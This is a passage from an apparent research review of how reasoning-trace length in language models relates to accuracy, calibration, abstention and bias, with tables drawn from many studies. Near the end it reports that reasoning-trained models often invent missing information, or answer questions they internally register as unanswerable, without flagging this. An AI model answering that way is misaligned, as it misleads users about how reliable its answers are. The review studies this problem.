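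A bad start can also make a model less likely to reach the right answer. Wang, Xu and colleagues cut incorrect traces after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of their length, had the model continue from there, and compared its accuracy with that of a fresh start on the same problem. For most incorrect traces, keeping just the first fifth lowered accuracy significantly, and keeping more lowered it further. When they read long traces, they typically found an early mistake, such as a wrong method, followed by a lot of unsuccessful work.

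They also trained models to abandon an unpromising trace and start again. The models did this about 0.5% of the time before training and over 30% of the time after. On questions that a conventionally trained version got right 51% of the time, the restarting version was right 82% of the time. The restarting models could use more tokens per answer, so the comparison does not control for token use. Still, the models could evidently solve many of these problems when they began well. Running traces in parallel also provides fresh starts, and the first-finish rule will often return a trace that avoided the early mistake.

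Training may make wrong traces longer. Dinardi and colleagues point to a common form of reinforcement learning that divides the reward for a trace by its length. The penalty per token for a wrong answer is then one-tenth as large in a 10,000-token trace as in a 1,000-token trace. A model that can tell when it is likely to be wrong can reduce the penalty per token by continuing to write. This would explain why doubtful traces are longer, but Dinardi and colleagues did not train any models to test it.

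### Symptom or cause

If length itself causes errors, a longer version of the same reasoning should be less accurate. Wang and Reid (2026) tested this in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* using the ordinary output of 25 models. They sampled each model repeatedly on the same questions and paired traces that followed the same plan but differed in length by a factor of at least 1.5. One language model judged whether the plans matched, and a second checked its judgments.

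When two traces follow the same plan, length makes almost no difference to accuracy. Among 13 reasoning models trained independently of DeepSeek's, the longer trace was less accurate by only half a percentage point on a set of 500 competition problems. For DeepSeek's distilled models, which include R1-32B, it was more accurate by about two points. Where longer traces were more accurate, the extra text tended to contain checks, while restating and elaborating made no difference. But matching plans also excludes many of the cases in which a model tried one approach, failed and changed to another, which is where Feng and colleagues found harm.

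In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy, and varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the natural setting, they sampled five responses per question and ranked them by length. In the controlled setting, they told the model how much to reason. If longer reasoning only accompanied errors and didn't cause them, accuracy should fall with length in the natural setting and stay level in the controlled one.

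The two settings agreed for Claude Opus 4 but not for DeepSeek-R1. In one task, the prompt says that you have an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits you have. When instructed to reason little or not at all, the models almost always gave the right answer, two. In both settings, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer, so the extra reasoning itself made this model less accurate. With five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest traces to 30% on its longest in the natural setting, but it did not fall this way in the controlled one. Its long traces therefore look more like a result of distraction than a cause of its errors.

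On logic puzzles, too, the decline was stronger and more consistent when the models chose their own length. In the longest traces, they tried every configuration and repeatedly doubted deductions they had already made. In a third task, the models predicted a student's grade from facts about the student's life. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Including a few solved examples in the prompt largely corrected this. Standard arithmetic benchmarks showed no such decline, so these failures depend on the task.

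*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what one person believes about another's beliefs. Long reasoning hurt performance on the most complex questions, while a higher effort setting made no significant difference on simpler ones. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) found that turning on reasoning made models worse at following instructions that demand precision. Longer final answers explained part of the loss, but trace length did not explain the pattern.

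Researchers have also changed length directly. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) repeatedly prompted models to wait and keep thinking. Accuracy rose with the first additions and fell with later ones. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that instructions to be brief greatly improved large models on some problems and hardly affected small ones. It concludes that verbosity causes errors in large models. The instructions caused the improvement, but they may have changed how the models approached the problems as well as how much they wrote.

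On competition mathematics, wrong traces are long mostly because the model started badly or made several failed attempts. Writing out the same plan at greater length leaves accuracy about the same. Extra text causes errors when it contains a failed attempt that influences later steps, or when it gives weight to irrelevant details in the question.

The first-finish rule can work even if length is only a symptom of a trace going wrong, because it picks a complete trace over those that are still running. A deadline cuts off a trace without providing another to use instead. If a model has spent 10,000 tokens on a wrong method, stopping it there will not supply the right one. Evidence that shorter traces are more accurate therefore doesn't justify cutting long traces short.

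These results also don't refute premise 2, which concerns only some questions. An average gain of seven points over a benchmark can include losses on a minority of its problems, and on the hardest GPQA questions the correct traces were no shorter than the incorrect ones.

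## When longer traces are better

The clearest case against short traces comes from the researchers who proposed the first-finish rule. Seven months after *First Finish Search* appeared, Agarwal and colleagues reported results for the rule on newer models in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute*. On AIME 2024, the first of eight Qwen3-32B traces to finish was right 40% of the time, while a majority vote among all eight was right 90% of the time. It is less clear how far this result extends, because other researchers have found the opposite for the same model.

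### Short and long traces in eight models

Agarwal and colleagues tested six reasoning models and two without special training for reasoning, using AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond. They called a question hard if the models' average accuracy on it was below the median for all questions, and a trace short if it was below its own model's median length over all questions. The percentages of correct answers were:

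| Model | Easy: short / long | Hard: short / long |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95 / 72 | 61 / 48 |
| QwQ-32B | 91 / 70 | 58 / 58 |
| DAPO-32B | 80 / 54 | 5 / 5 |
| R1-32B | 92 / 62 | 33 / 34 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92 / 85 | 48 / 53 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75 / 63 | 22 / 45 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct (non-reasoning) | 90 / 52 | 51 / 20 |
| DeepSeek-Chat (non-reasoning) | 47 / 22 | 12 / 6 |

On easy questions, short traces were more accurate in every model. On hard questions, the reasoning models differed. Agarwal and colleagues call R1, QwQ-32B and DAPO-32B short-horizon models, meaning that their shorter traces are better at every difficulty. They call R1-32B, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-32B long-horizon models, meaning that their longer traces are better on hard questions.

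Some of these labels are based on little or no difference in performance. On hard questions, QwQ-32B and DAPO-32B did equally well with short and long traces, and R1-32B did only one point better with long ones. Only R1 and Qwen3-32B show a large difference, in opposite directions.

The same study also compares traces for the same question, by taking the first and the last of eight to finish. Across the 60 AIME problems, the numbers of correct answers were:

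| Model | First to finish | Last to finish | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47 | 36 | 49 |
| QwQ-32B | 45 | 41 | 49 |
| DAPO-32B | 27 | 25 | 30 |
| R1-32B | 39 | 31 | 42 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 46 | 48 | 49 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 47 | 51 |

R1-32B did better with the first trace than with the last, despite its label. The last trace got two more problems right than the first for gpt-oss-120b, and 23 more for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B's gap was much smaller on GPQA Diamond, where the first trace scored 63.1%, the last 66.7% and the vote 69.2%.

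Starting more traces made the first finishers more accurate in the short-horizon models but less accurate in the long-horizon ones. The earlier example of quick, careless traces predicts this kind of decline.

Voting among only the longest traces also never beat voting among all of them when both used the same number of tokens, even in the long-horizon models. Every trace has to finish before the longest can be identified, so leaving out the others saves no tokens and loses their votes. Qwen3-32B's problem therefore seems to lie in its very shortest traces.

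### Whether the early finishers had reasoned

Those traces may have contained little or no reasoning. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that Qwen3 models can answer with or without a thinking phase. If a tenth of Qwen3-32B's traces had skipped that phase, 57% of sets of eight would have included at least one such trace, and in those cases the first-finish rule would usually have returned a trace without thinking.

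Agarwal and colleagues do not describe the early traces, but they do report token counts. Averaged over the benchmarks, Qwen3-32B's first trace to finish took 3,500 tokens and its last took 19,300. For QwQ-32B the figures were 9,600 and 18,300. Qwen3-32B's average of 3,500 tokens means that its early finishers did not all skip their reasoning, but they could easily have been a mixture of near-empty traces and full ones.

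In Dinardi and colleagues' experiment, choosing the shortest of five traces made Qwen3-32B slightly more accurate, which makes a mixture more plausible. If the model's short reasoning were generally poor, accuracy should have fallen. But the model may have seen many of the test questions in training, and it can answer familiar questions correctly with little reasoning.

The reported savings also look too large. Agarwal and colleagues give a total of 3,900 tokens for the first-finish rule on Qwen3-32B, but running eight traces in parallel until one ends at 3,500 tokens would use about 28,000. That is still less than a third of the 89,600 tokens that voting used.

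### The explanation from training

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the two horizons to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several answers to a question and scores each against the group's average. The usual form of GRPO has the length bias that Dinardi and colleagues suggested as a cause of long wrong traces. Alibaba trained Qwen3 with GSPO (group sequence policy optimization). According to Agarwal and colleagues, models trained with GRPO cannot keep long reasoning coherent, while GSPO remains stable over long traces.

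Results from the six reasoning models weakly support this explanation. DAPO-32B is named after an algorithm intended to reduce GRPO's length bias, but it is one of the short-horizon models. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that DAPO induces as much bias as GRPO, but the result could equally mean that the bias does not cause the pattern. R1-32B was trained on R1's traces through supervised fine-tuning, yet the two models received opposite labels.

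Even the claim about Qwen3 is uncertain. Alibaba published its technical report on the Qwen3 models in May 2025, and the paper that introduced GSPO followed in July. The models also differ in size and training data. A proper test would be to train the same starting model with each algorithm and compare the results.

### Two findings about hard questions

Feng and colleagues tested four of the same models, R1, R1-32B, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-32B, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In mathematics, they found that shorter traces were most consistently linked to correct answers on the harder questions. Qwen3 models do not generally do better with longer traces, either. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B's incorrect answers tended to have longer traces on three datasets, though it did not compare traces for the same question.

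The studies conflict partly because they define a short trace differently. Feng and colleagues compared each trace with the average length for its own question. In their table of easy and hard questions, Agarwal and colleagues compared each trace with the model's median over all questions. With Agarwal and colleagues' method, a hard question that usually takes a model 6,000 tokens contributes mostly to the short group, and one that usually takes 20,000 contributes mostly to the long group. They reduced this imbalance by including only cases that had both short and long traces, but a question with seven short traces and one long one still contributes mostly to the short group.

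This mixing would normally make the short group look better, because questions with short traces tend to be easier. It is therefore more likely to hide an advantage for long traces than to create one. The exception would be a set of trick questions that the model answers quickly and wrongly. Mixing also cannot explain why Qwen3-32B's first finisher did so badly on AIME, because that comparison is between traces for the same question.

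The studies also define difficulty differently. Feng and colleagues used human labels, with six levels in mathematics, and left out questions that a model always or never got right, since these can't show how length relates to correctness. Strong models get most low-level questions right every time, so the stronger link at levels four to six may arise partly because those levels contain more questions that a model gets right only some of the time. Feng and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that easy questions can be solved in many ways, so the choice of method matters less.

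Finally, a correlation uses every trace for a question, while the first-finish rule returns only the first to finish. Both findings can hold for the same model if accuracy rises and then falls with length.

### The shortest trace and the average trace

Suppose that for some question, 10% of a model's traces end after 1,000 tokens, and 10% of those are correct. Another 60% end after 8,000 tokens, and 90% of those are correct. The remaining 30% end after 16,000 tokens, and 40% of those are correct. Overall, 67% of traces are correct. Correct traces average 9,300 tokens and incorrect ones 10,500, so length and correctness are negatively correlated, as in most of Feng and colleagues' results.

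If a system now starts eight traces and returns the first to finish, there is a 57% chance that at least one is a 1,000-token trace. Otherwise, the first to finish is almost certain to be an 8,000-token trace. The returned answer is therefore right about 44% of the time (0.57 × 10% + 0.43 × 90%). Returning the first trace to finish lowers accuracy by 23 points on this question, even though its correct traces are shorter on average.

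Something similar may explain why the first-finish rule lowered DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on two benchmarks, although the model's correct traces were shorter on average. In *First Finish Search*, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the lengths of the model's incorrect traces had a standard deviation of 3,200 tokens, twice that of the correct ones. With a spread that wide, some incorrect traces can be very short, so the shortest traces can be less likely to be correct than moderately short ones.

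Their normal model makes this precise. With μ₁ and σ₁ for the lengths of correct traces and μ₂ and σ₂ for incorrect ones, and with σ₂ greater than σ₁, the trace most likely to be right has length

x* = (μ₁/σ₁² − μ₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² − 1/σ₂²)

The chance of being right is highest at length x* and falls on either side. For DeepSeek-V3, x* is about 1,400 tokens. If half of all traces are right, a trace of that length has a 74% chance of being right, and the chance falls to about two-thirds as length approaches zero. For R1-32B and QwQ-32B, x* is negative, so the predicted chance of being right always falls as traces get longer. These estimates pool many AIME questions, so they don't show the best length for any single question.

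DeepSeek-Chat, in the December study, is a more direct example of longer traces doing better. The first of its eight traces to finish was correct on 15 of the 60 AIME problems, and the last was correct on 20. On GPQA Diamond, the first scored 48.5% and the last 53.0%. However, its short traces were about twice as accurate as its long ones on both easy and hard questions.

Small reasoning models are often most accurate when their traces are slightly longer than the shortest ones. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) sampled ten traces per question from two models with 1.5 billion parameters and ranked each question's traces by length. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). The model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was most accurate with its fourth-shortest traces on GSM8K and its second-shortest on MATH.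 DeepScaleR-1.5B was most accurate with its second-shortest traces on GSM8K and its shortest on MATH. Beyond these lengths, accuracy declined as traces became longer.

A test with four traces can miss a problem that appears with eight, because the first trace to finish is on average at the 20th percentile of length with four traces and at the 11th with eight.

### Accuracy across the range of lengths

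Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, drew three traces for each of 150 problems from MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH. They sorted each model's 450 traces by length and divided them into tenths. The percentages of correct answers, from the shortest tenth to the longest, were:

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
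| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 91 | 93 | 93 | 84 | 84 | 84 | 80 | 62 | 44 |
| QwQ-32B | 84 | 84 | 80 | 93 | 80 | 73 | 76 | 67 | 67 | 73 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 84 | 71 | 91 | 84 | 87 | 69 | 73 | 76 | 51 | 24 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 93 | 100 | 89 | 78 | 76 | 76 | 71 | 76 | 69 | 84 |

These figures combine traces from different questions, and the shortest tenth should contain the easiest questions. Even so, the shortest tenth was not the most accurate for any of the four models. The evidence is weak because each tenth has only 45 traces. R1's rise from 80% to 93% is a difference of six traces, which could come from two problems.

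The differences are larger among the longest traces. Accuracy fell to 44% for R1 and 24% for R1-Distill-7B, but Qwen3-30B-Thinking recovered to 84% in the longest tenth of its traces. Zhai and colleagues suggest that R1 and its distilled version write long traces when they are struggling, while QwQ-32B and Qwen3 do so as a matter of style, adding checks and restatements that neither help nor harm.

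Token limits may also have contributed. The stated limit was 8,192 tokens, but the longest tenth of Qwen3-30B-Thinking's traces averaged 8,898 words. Since a word takes at least one token, the limit evidently did not apply to all of that model's traces. If it applied to R1's, some of R1's longest traces may have been wrong only because they were cut off.

### Questions a model can partly solve

*To Think or Not to Think* (He et al.) found that length mattered mainly on questions a model got right between 25% and 75% of the time. Depending on the model, these made up 20 to 36 of the 500 problems in MATH-500 and 25 to 82 of the 1,319 in GSM8K. The choice between a short trace and a long one would therefore have mattered mainly on 2% to 7% of the questions.

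The flat results for the other groups are partly due to how He and colleagues formed them. They sorted questions by accuracy, so at most 25% of the traces for a hard question are correct. If short traces are right 15% of the time on such a question and long ones 5%, the short traces are three times as likely to be right, but the ten-point difference looks small on a graph. On 30% to 41% of the hard questions, all 64 traces were wrong, so length could not affect accuracy.

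He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning with no reward for length, then compared the accuracy of the shorter and longer halves of its answers to each question. On partly solvable questions from AIME 2025, the two halves differed by 56 points on average. This figure doesn't show which half was more accurate, and chance inflates it when there are few answers per question.

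This helps reconcile the studies. Questions that Qwen3-32B gets right 22% or 45% of the time are hard by Agarwal and colleagues' definition, but He and colleagues would count many of them as partly solvable. Feng and colleagues kept only questions that a model sometimes got right. All three studies therefore found strong effects of length where it was uncertain whether the model would answer correctly, and they disagree only about the direction of the effect.

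### Traces that never finish

The results of all these experiments depend on how researchers treat traces that reach a token limit. Hassid and colleagues dropped them when comparing the shortest and longest traces. In *First Finish Search*, Agarwal and colleagues counted them as wrong because they usually contain no answer. Hariri and colleagues also recommend counting such a trace as a completed attempt with an invalid answer.

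Either choice can distort the relation between length and correctness. Take 100 traces for one question and a limit of 16,000 tokens. Forty traces end before 8,000 tokens and are right 50% of the time. Another forty end between 8,000 and 16,000 and are also right 50% of the time. The last twenty reach the limit. The measured accuracy of all traces longer than 8,000 tokens then depends on how researchers treat those twenty:

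| Accuracy of the last twenty if allowed to finish | No limit | Dropped | Counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 50% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 0% | 33% | 50% | 33% |

Dropping the unfinished traces always gives 50% accuracy, the same as for the short traces, so length appears not to matter. Dropping them hides a benefit of long reasoning if they would have been right, and a harm if they would have been wrong. Counting them as wrong always makes the long traces look worse than the short ones, even if every unfinished trace would have been right.

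Counting unfinished traces as wrong is still right for an operator who will use the same limit, because the customer gets no answer from them. But it gives poor evidence about whether long reasoning is worse, or what would happen under a higher limit.

The distortion is greatest on hard questions, where more traces reach the limit. In Hassid and colleagues' results on the HMMT problems, the longest finished trace from R1-670B averaged 27,670 tokens, close to the limit of 32,768. Traces that needed 40,000 tokens to reach the right answer could not appear in those results. In Su and colleagues' experiment, incorrect answers on MATH averaged more than 6,000 tokens under a limit of about 8,000, which suggests that many were cut off.

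Limits also varied within the December study, from 8,000 tokens for gpt-oss-120b to 16,000 or 32,000 for Qwen3-32B, depending on the benchmark, and 5,000 for Qwen3-235B-Instruct. If Agarwal and colleagues again counted unfinished traces as wrong, the limits would have made long traces look worse. That cannot explain why longer traces did better for gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-32B, but it may exaggerate the advantage of short traces in Qwen3-235B-Instruct.

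### When the link holds, vanishes or reverses

Shorter traces are more often right when the model can solve a problem but not reliably, and the extra length comes mostly from failed attempts. The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1 on competition mathematics. Even there, the evidence covers only traces that finish within the length limit, and only the number of traces the researchers sampled.

The link between shorter traces and correct answers disappears when a model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. It can also disappear on hard questions outside mathematics. In the hardest third of GPQA Diamond, Hassid and colleagues found that R1-670B's correct and incorrect traces both averaged 17,900 tokens. For the other three models, correct traces were 200 to 500 tokens longer than incorrect ones.

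The link between shortness and accuracy reverses among the shortest traces when some of them stop before doing work that the question requires. If the system starts many traces at once, a small share of these is enough to make the first-finish rule unreliable, even when the average correct trace is shorter than the average incorrect one. An operator can check for this by comparing the accuracy of the first finisher with that of a randomly chosen trace, using the same questions, settings and number of traces as in actual use. Operators can't safely rely on a published result for the same model instead, because choosing the shortest trace slightly improved Qwen3-32B's accuracy in Dinardi and colleagues' experiment but severely reduced it in Agarwal and colleagues'.

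## Whether short traces contain less checking and doubt

Premise 3 is that the traces compute-aware rules pass over contain more checking and hedging. Length alone can't show whether this is true, because "careful" can describe a trace that is long, includes checks of its earlier steps, includes expressions of doubt, or ends in a suitably qualified answer. These features often occur together, but any of them can occur alone.

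Take the question "A coat costs £40 after a 20% discount. What was the full price?" and two invented traces:

> The sale price is 80% of the full price, so the full price is 40 / 0.8 = 50. Check: 20% of 50 is 10, and 50 − 10 = 40. Answer: £50, assuming there was only one discount.

> The coat costs £40 now, but it must have cost more before the sale. Hmm, how much more? The discount was 20%, and 20% of 40 is 8. Wait, should I add that or subtract it? The full price was higher, so I should add it. I'm not sure whether it needs rounding, but 8 is already a whole number. 40 + 8 = 48. Answer: £48.

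The £50 trace is little more than half as long as the £48 one, yet it includes a check of the result and a stated assumption. The £48 trace expresses a lot of doubt but includes no check of the answer. A check would have shown that the answer was wrong, since 20% off £48 leaves £38.40. In this example, the first-finish rule would return the £50 trace, which is the more careful one.

### Words that signal doubt

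Hassid and colleagues counted words and phrases that suggest a model is changing course, including "but", "wait", "however", "alternatively", "not sure" and "hmm". The £48 trace has five of them and the £50 trace has none. The average counts per trace were:

| Model | Mathematics: correct / incorrect | GPQA Diamond: correct / incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 106 / 269 | 89 / 107 |
| R1-32B | 95 / 352 | 92 / 173 |
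| QwQ-32B | 182 / 269 | 152 / 241 |
| R1-670B | 188 / 323 | 122 / 237 |

Incorrect traces are also longer, so they have more room for such words. But in mathematics, R1-32B wrote one every 117 tokens in correct traces and one every 63 in incorrect ones, so length doesn't explain the whole difference. Hassid and colleagues also compared traces of similar length. For two of the models, the counts in mathematics were:

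| Thousands of tokens | 0–5 | 5–10 | 10–15 | 15–20 | 20–25 | 25–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-32B: correct / incorrect | 29 / 74 | 88 / 166 | 171 / 279 | 244 / 351 | 334 / 370 | 268 / 355 |
| R1-670B: correct / incorrect | 58 / 27 | 100 / 86 | 143 / 184 | 222 / 203 | 264 / 254 | 309 / 289 |

R1-32B's incorrect traces contained more of these words than its correct traces at every length. R1-670B was the exception among the four models, with more of them in its correct traces at most lengths.

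For premise 3, comparing short and long traces is more useful. R1-32B's correct traces had 88 doubt words when they were 5,000 to 10,000 tokens long, and 334 when they were 20,000 to 25,000. In both ranges, the correct traces of all four models had roughly 12 to 16 doubt words per thousand tokens. These counts pool different questions. But if the rate is this steady, the first trace to finish a given question will usually contain fewer doubt words in total because it is shorter, though not necessarily fewer per thousand tokens.

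Length still doesn't fully determine how much doubt a trace contains. *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026), a study of how to choose training examples, counts similar words, which it calls pivots. It reports a correlation of 0.54 between the number of pivots and the length of a response, so length accounts for only about 29% of the variation in the number of pivots.

### Whether doubt causes mistakes

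Hassid and colleagues' counts don't show that doubt causes errors. If a model gets x = 7 by one method and x = 9 by another, "wait" is a reasonable response, and deleting the word would leave the contradiction in place. Such a contradiction can cause both the doubt and the extra length. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) compared models' answers with and without reasoning. Traces were at least 21% longer in the half of cases where the two answers differed more.

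Even the comparison at equal length mixes easy questions with hard ones, and *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters. The researchers had GPT-4o label 15,282 traces from 15 small models for several kinds of behaviour, including stating doubt and self-correction (revising an earlier step). Among text-only models, traces that stated doubt were right 13.9 percentage points less often than traces that did not. They then sampled eight traces from Qwen3-4B for each of 250 mathematics problems and compared traces for the same problem. In the model's reasoning version, traces that stated doubt were right 0.6 points more often, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

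By contrast, traces that contained self-correction were right more often, by 12.4 points in the pooled data and by 26.7 points when traces were compared within a problem. If this is correct, a rule that passes over doubt loses little accuracy, but one that passes over self-correction could lose a lot. The size of the gap is uncertain because GPT-4o had the right answer while labelling, and may have been more likely to label a change as a correction when it led to that answer.

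### More checking and lower accuracy

Feng and colleagues measured checking more broadly and mostly found the opposite. They split each trace into chunks and had Meta's Llama 4 Maverick label each chunk as progress or review. Review meant text that reads, checks, restates or deletes earlier material without moving the solution forward. The review ratio is the share of a trace's characters in review chunks. Among traces for the same question, most of the ten models were more accurate when this ratio was lower.

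The two results are compatible, because rereading a step and finding no error raises the review ratio but doesn't count as self-correction. Restating the question doesn't count as self-correction either. A model that is making no progress on a problem may do both often.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the exception, because its mathematics traces were more accurate when review made up a larger share of them. Its accuracy still fell as the failed-step fraction rose, so its checking was evidently not just a sign of abandoned attempts. Whether a rule that favours less checking does harm therefore depends on what the model does when it checks.

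The review ratio also can't show whether the first finisher has done less checking. Suppose a model always spends its last 1,000 tokens testing its answer. Review then makes up 20% of a 5,000-token trace and 10% of a 10,000-token trace, even though both contain the same amount of checking.

### Confidence when the model is asked for it

Users often see only the final answer, so doubt in the trace helps them only if the answer expresses it too. One test is to ask the model how confident it is in its answer. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence. If a model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, that group's gap is 20 points.

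*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, R1-32B had a calibration error of 4.2 points and its non-reasoning counterpart had one of 12.9, although both were right about 72% of the time.

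They then edited R1-32B's traces and had the model answer again. One version removed or reworded phrases such as "I think" and "maybe". Another cut out the detours, leaving only the steps that led directly to the answer. The results, in percent for accuracy and in points for calibration error, were:

| Trace | TriviaQA: accuracy / error | NonambigQA: accuracy / error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7 / 4.2 | 49.1 / 19.5 |
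| Without doubt phrases | 72.6 / 10.9 | 50.0 / 26.2 |
| Without detours | 73.1 / 16.1 | 50.0 / 34.1 |
| No reasoning | 69.7 / 15.0 | 45.7 / 35.9 |

Removing the detours left the model as accurate as before but about as overconfident as if it hadn't reasoned at all. A benchmark that scores only final answers would show no loss. This is the best evidence that shorter reasoning can deprive users of a warning that an answer may be wrong, even when accuracy doesn't fall.

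With the doubt phrases removed, the model almost always stated a confidence of either 95% or 65%. These numbers were less accurate than before, but they separated right answers from wrong ones better. An operator who knew this could adjust for the inaccuracy.

An edited trace also differs from one that was short to begin with. A model may write a trace without detours because it recalls the answer at once, and its high confidence may then be justified. The finding applies more directly to deadlines. When Yoon and colleagues stopped traces at each tenth of their length and asked for an answer and a confidence level, the reasoning models' calibration generally improved as the trace went on. Adding "Wait" to make a model continue after it had finished did not reliably improve calibration further.

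Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, found a similar pattern on problems with many right answers, such as listing every timetable that avoids a clash. They compared a model's confidence in its list with the share of all solutions that the list contained. Without long reasoning, models had calibration errors above 78 points, because they listed a few solutions and were nearly certain that there were no others. Long reasoning reduced the error to single digits for OpenAI's o4-mini, but the error stayed above 56 points for the open models. Models also stated lower confidence after longer traces. Most of these comparisons are between different models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, so training may explain part of the difference.

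Long reasoning could plausibly cause overconfidence. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that a model commits to an answer early and that the text it generates afterwards, conditioned on that answer, mostly supports it. The model's confidence then grows while its chance of being right stays the same. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) found a similar effect in tests for bias, where thinking made models more confident in whichever answer they were already drifting towards.

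Hiremath and Hiremath's own measurements don't establish the effect. They tested a range of reasoning budgets on only one model, Llama-3.1-8B, using 47 trick questions. Its calibration error was lowest, at 1.5 points, with the largest budget. But they also report that its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by more than 25 points at every budget. If both figures describe the same answers, one must be wrong, because calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

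### Doubt that the model has to volunteer

Most users don't ask how confident a model is, so they depend on it to say unprompted when it can't answer reliably. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do this, using more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, which can't be answered without the dog's weight. A response counted as an abstention if it declined to answer directly, which includes stating uncertainty or pointing out what is missing.

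Two models trained to reason, s1.1 and a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, abstained from answering 24% less often on average than the models they were built from. When a question lacked necessary information, they often invented it and answered as if the user had supplied it.

Kirichenko and colleagues also cut off s1.1's reasoning at limits between 512 and 4,096 tokens. Higher limits made the model more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention on unanswerable ones did not improve on one set of mathematics problems and declined on another. The Llama model showed the same trend. Changing the effort setting of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

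The traces contained more doubt than the answers. In many cases the model wrote that information was missing, then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models detect internally that a problem is unsolvable but still answer it. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the cause is that training rewards definite, correct answers.

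This conflicts less with the calibration studies than it appears to, because Yoon and colleagues instructed their models to state a confidence level, while Kirichenko and colleagues left it to the model to raise a problem. Longer reasoning seems to give a model better information about whether it is right, but the model doesn't reliably include that information in its answer unless prompted to.

Premise 3 is therefore well supported for doubt within the trace but poorly supported for doubt in an ordinary answer. If the model would have answered definitely anyway, the user loses no warning when the trace is shorter. A shorter trace can remove more information about doubt when a system asks for confidence levels or passes the trace to a person or another model for review.

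### Long traces that are not careful

A careful answer to a multiple-choice question shouldn't depend on whether the right option is labelled A or D. *More Thinking, More Bias* (2026) tested this in thirteen combinations of model and benchmark, with four small models and the full DeepSeek-R1. In twelve of the thirteen, questions with longer traces showed more position bias, a preference for options in certain places on the list. The correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.41 after controlling for accuracy.

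Controlling for accuracy doesn't remove every difference between questions, so the study also cut traces at different points and had the model continue from there. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the share of continuations that switched to an option in a favoured position rose from 16% at early cuts to 32% at late ones. The full DeepSeek-R1 showed almost no bias overall, with a score of 0.019, but the score reached 0.071 in the longest quarter of traces.

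Other studies disagree about whether reasoning reduces bias:

- *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) had four small models explain their reasoning before choosing between options. Position bias became stronger in three of them and changed direction in the fourth.
- *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested for human-like biases such as anchoring, which is being drawn towards a number mentioned earlier. In four model families, the reasoning model was no less biased than its non-reasoning counterpart.
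- *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) gave models several documents and varied where the relevant one appeared. Reasoning models were less affected by its position than other models were.

The result most directly relevant to the first-finish rule comes from *Value Leakage* (2026), which examined whether models' numerical estimates lean towards the side of a threshold that suits the models' values. With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, at a very high effort setting, longer traces were less biased on eight of nine questions. *Value Leakage* warns against concluding that longer reasoning reduces bias. Most models gave their first estimate less scrutiny when it fell on the side they favoured, writing shorter traces and making fewer separate estimates.

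The warning matters for anyone who hopes to reduce bias by making a model reason for longer. It does not show that returning the first trace to finish avoids bias. If most traces that finish early began with a welcome estimate, this rule will return welcome estimates more often than the model produces them.

### The disagreement that a single trace conceals

The first-finish rule also discards information about whether the traces agree, regardless of their length. Suppose eight traces all finish, and five answer "yes" while three answer "no". The majority answer is "yes", but the split is a reason for doubt. A system that has all eight answers can report the split, add a caution or pass the question to a person. A system that stops at the first "yes" cannot detect the disagreement.

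The split is informative because it depends on how consistently the model answers. Eight traces will split 5–3 or evenly about 0.6% of the time if the model gives the same answer in 95% of its traces, but about 59% of the time if it gives one answer in 62.5% of them and the same alternative in the rest. Returning only one trace loses this signal, even if that trace is the longest or chosen at random, or if all the traces have the same length.

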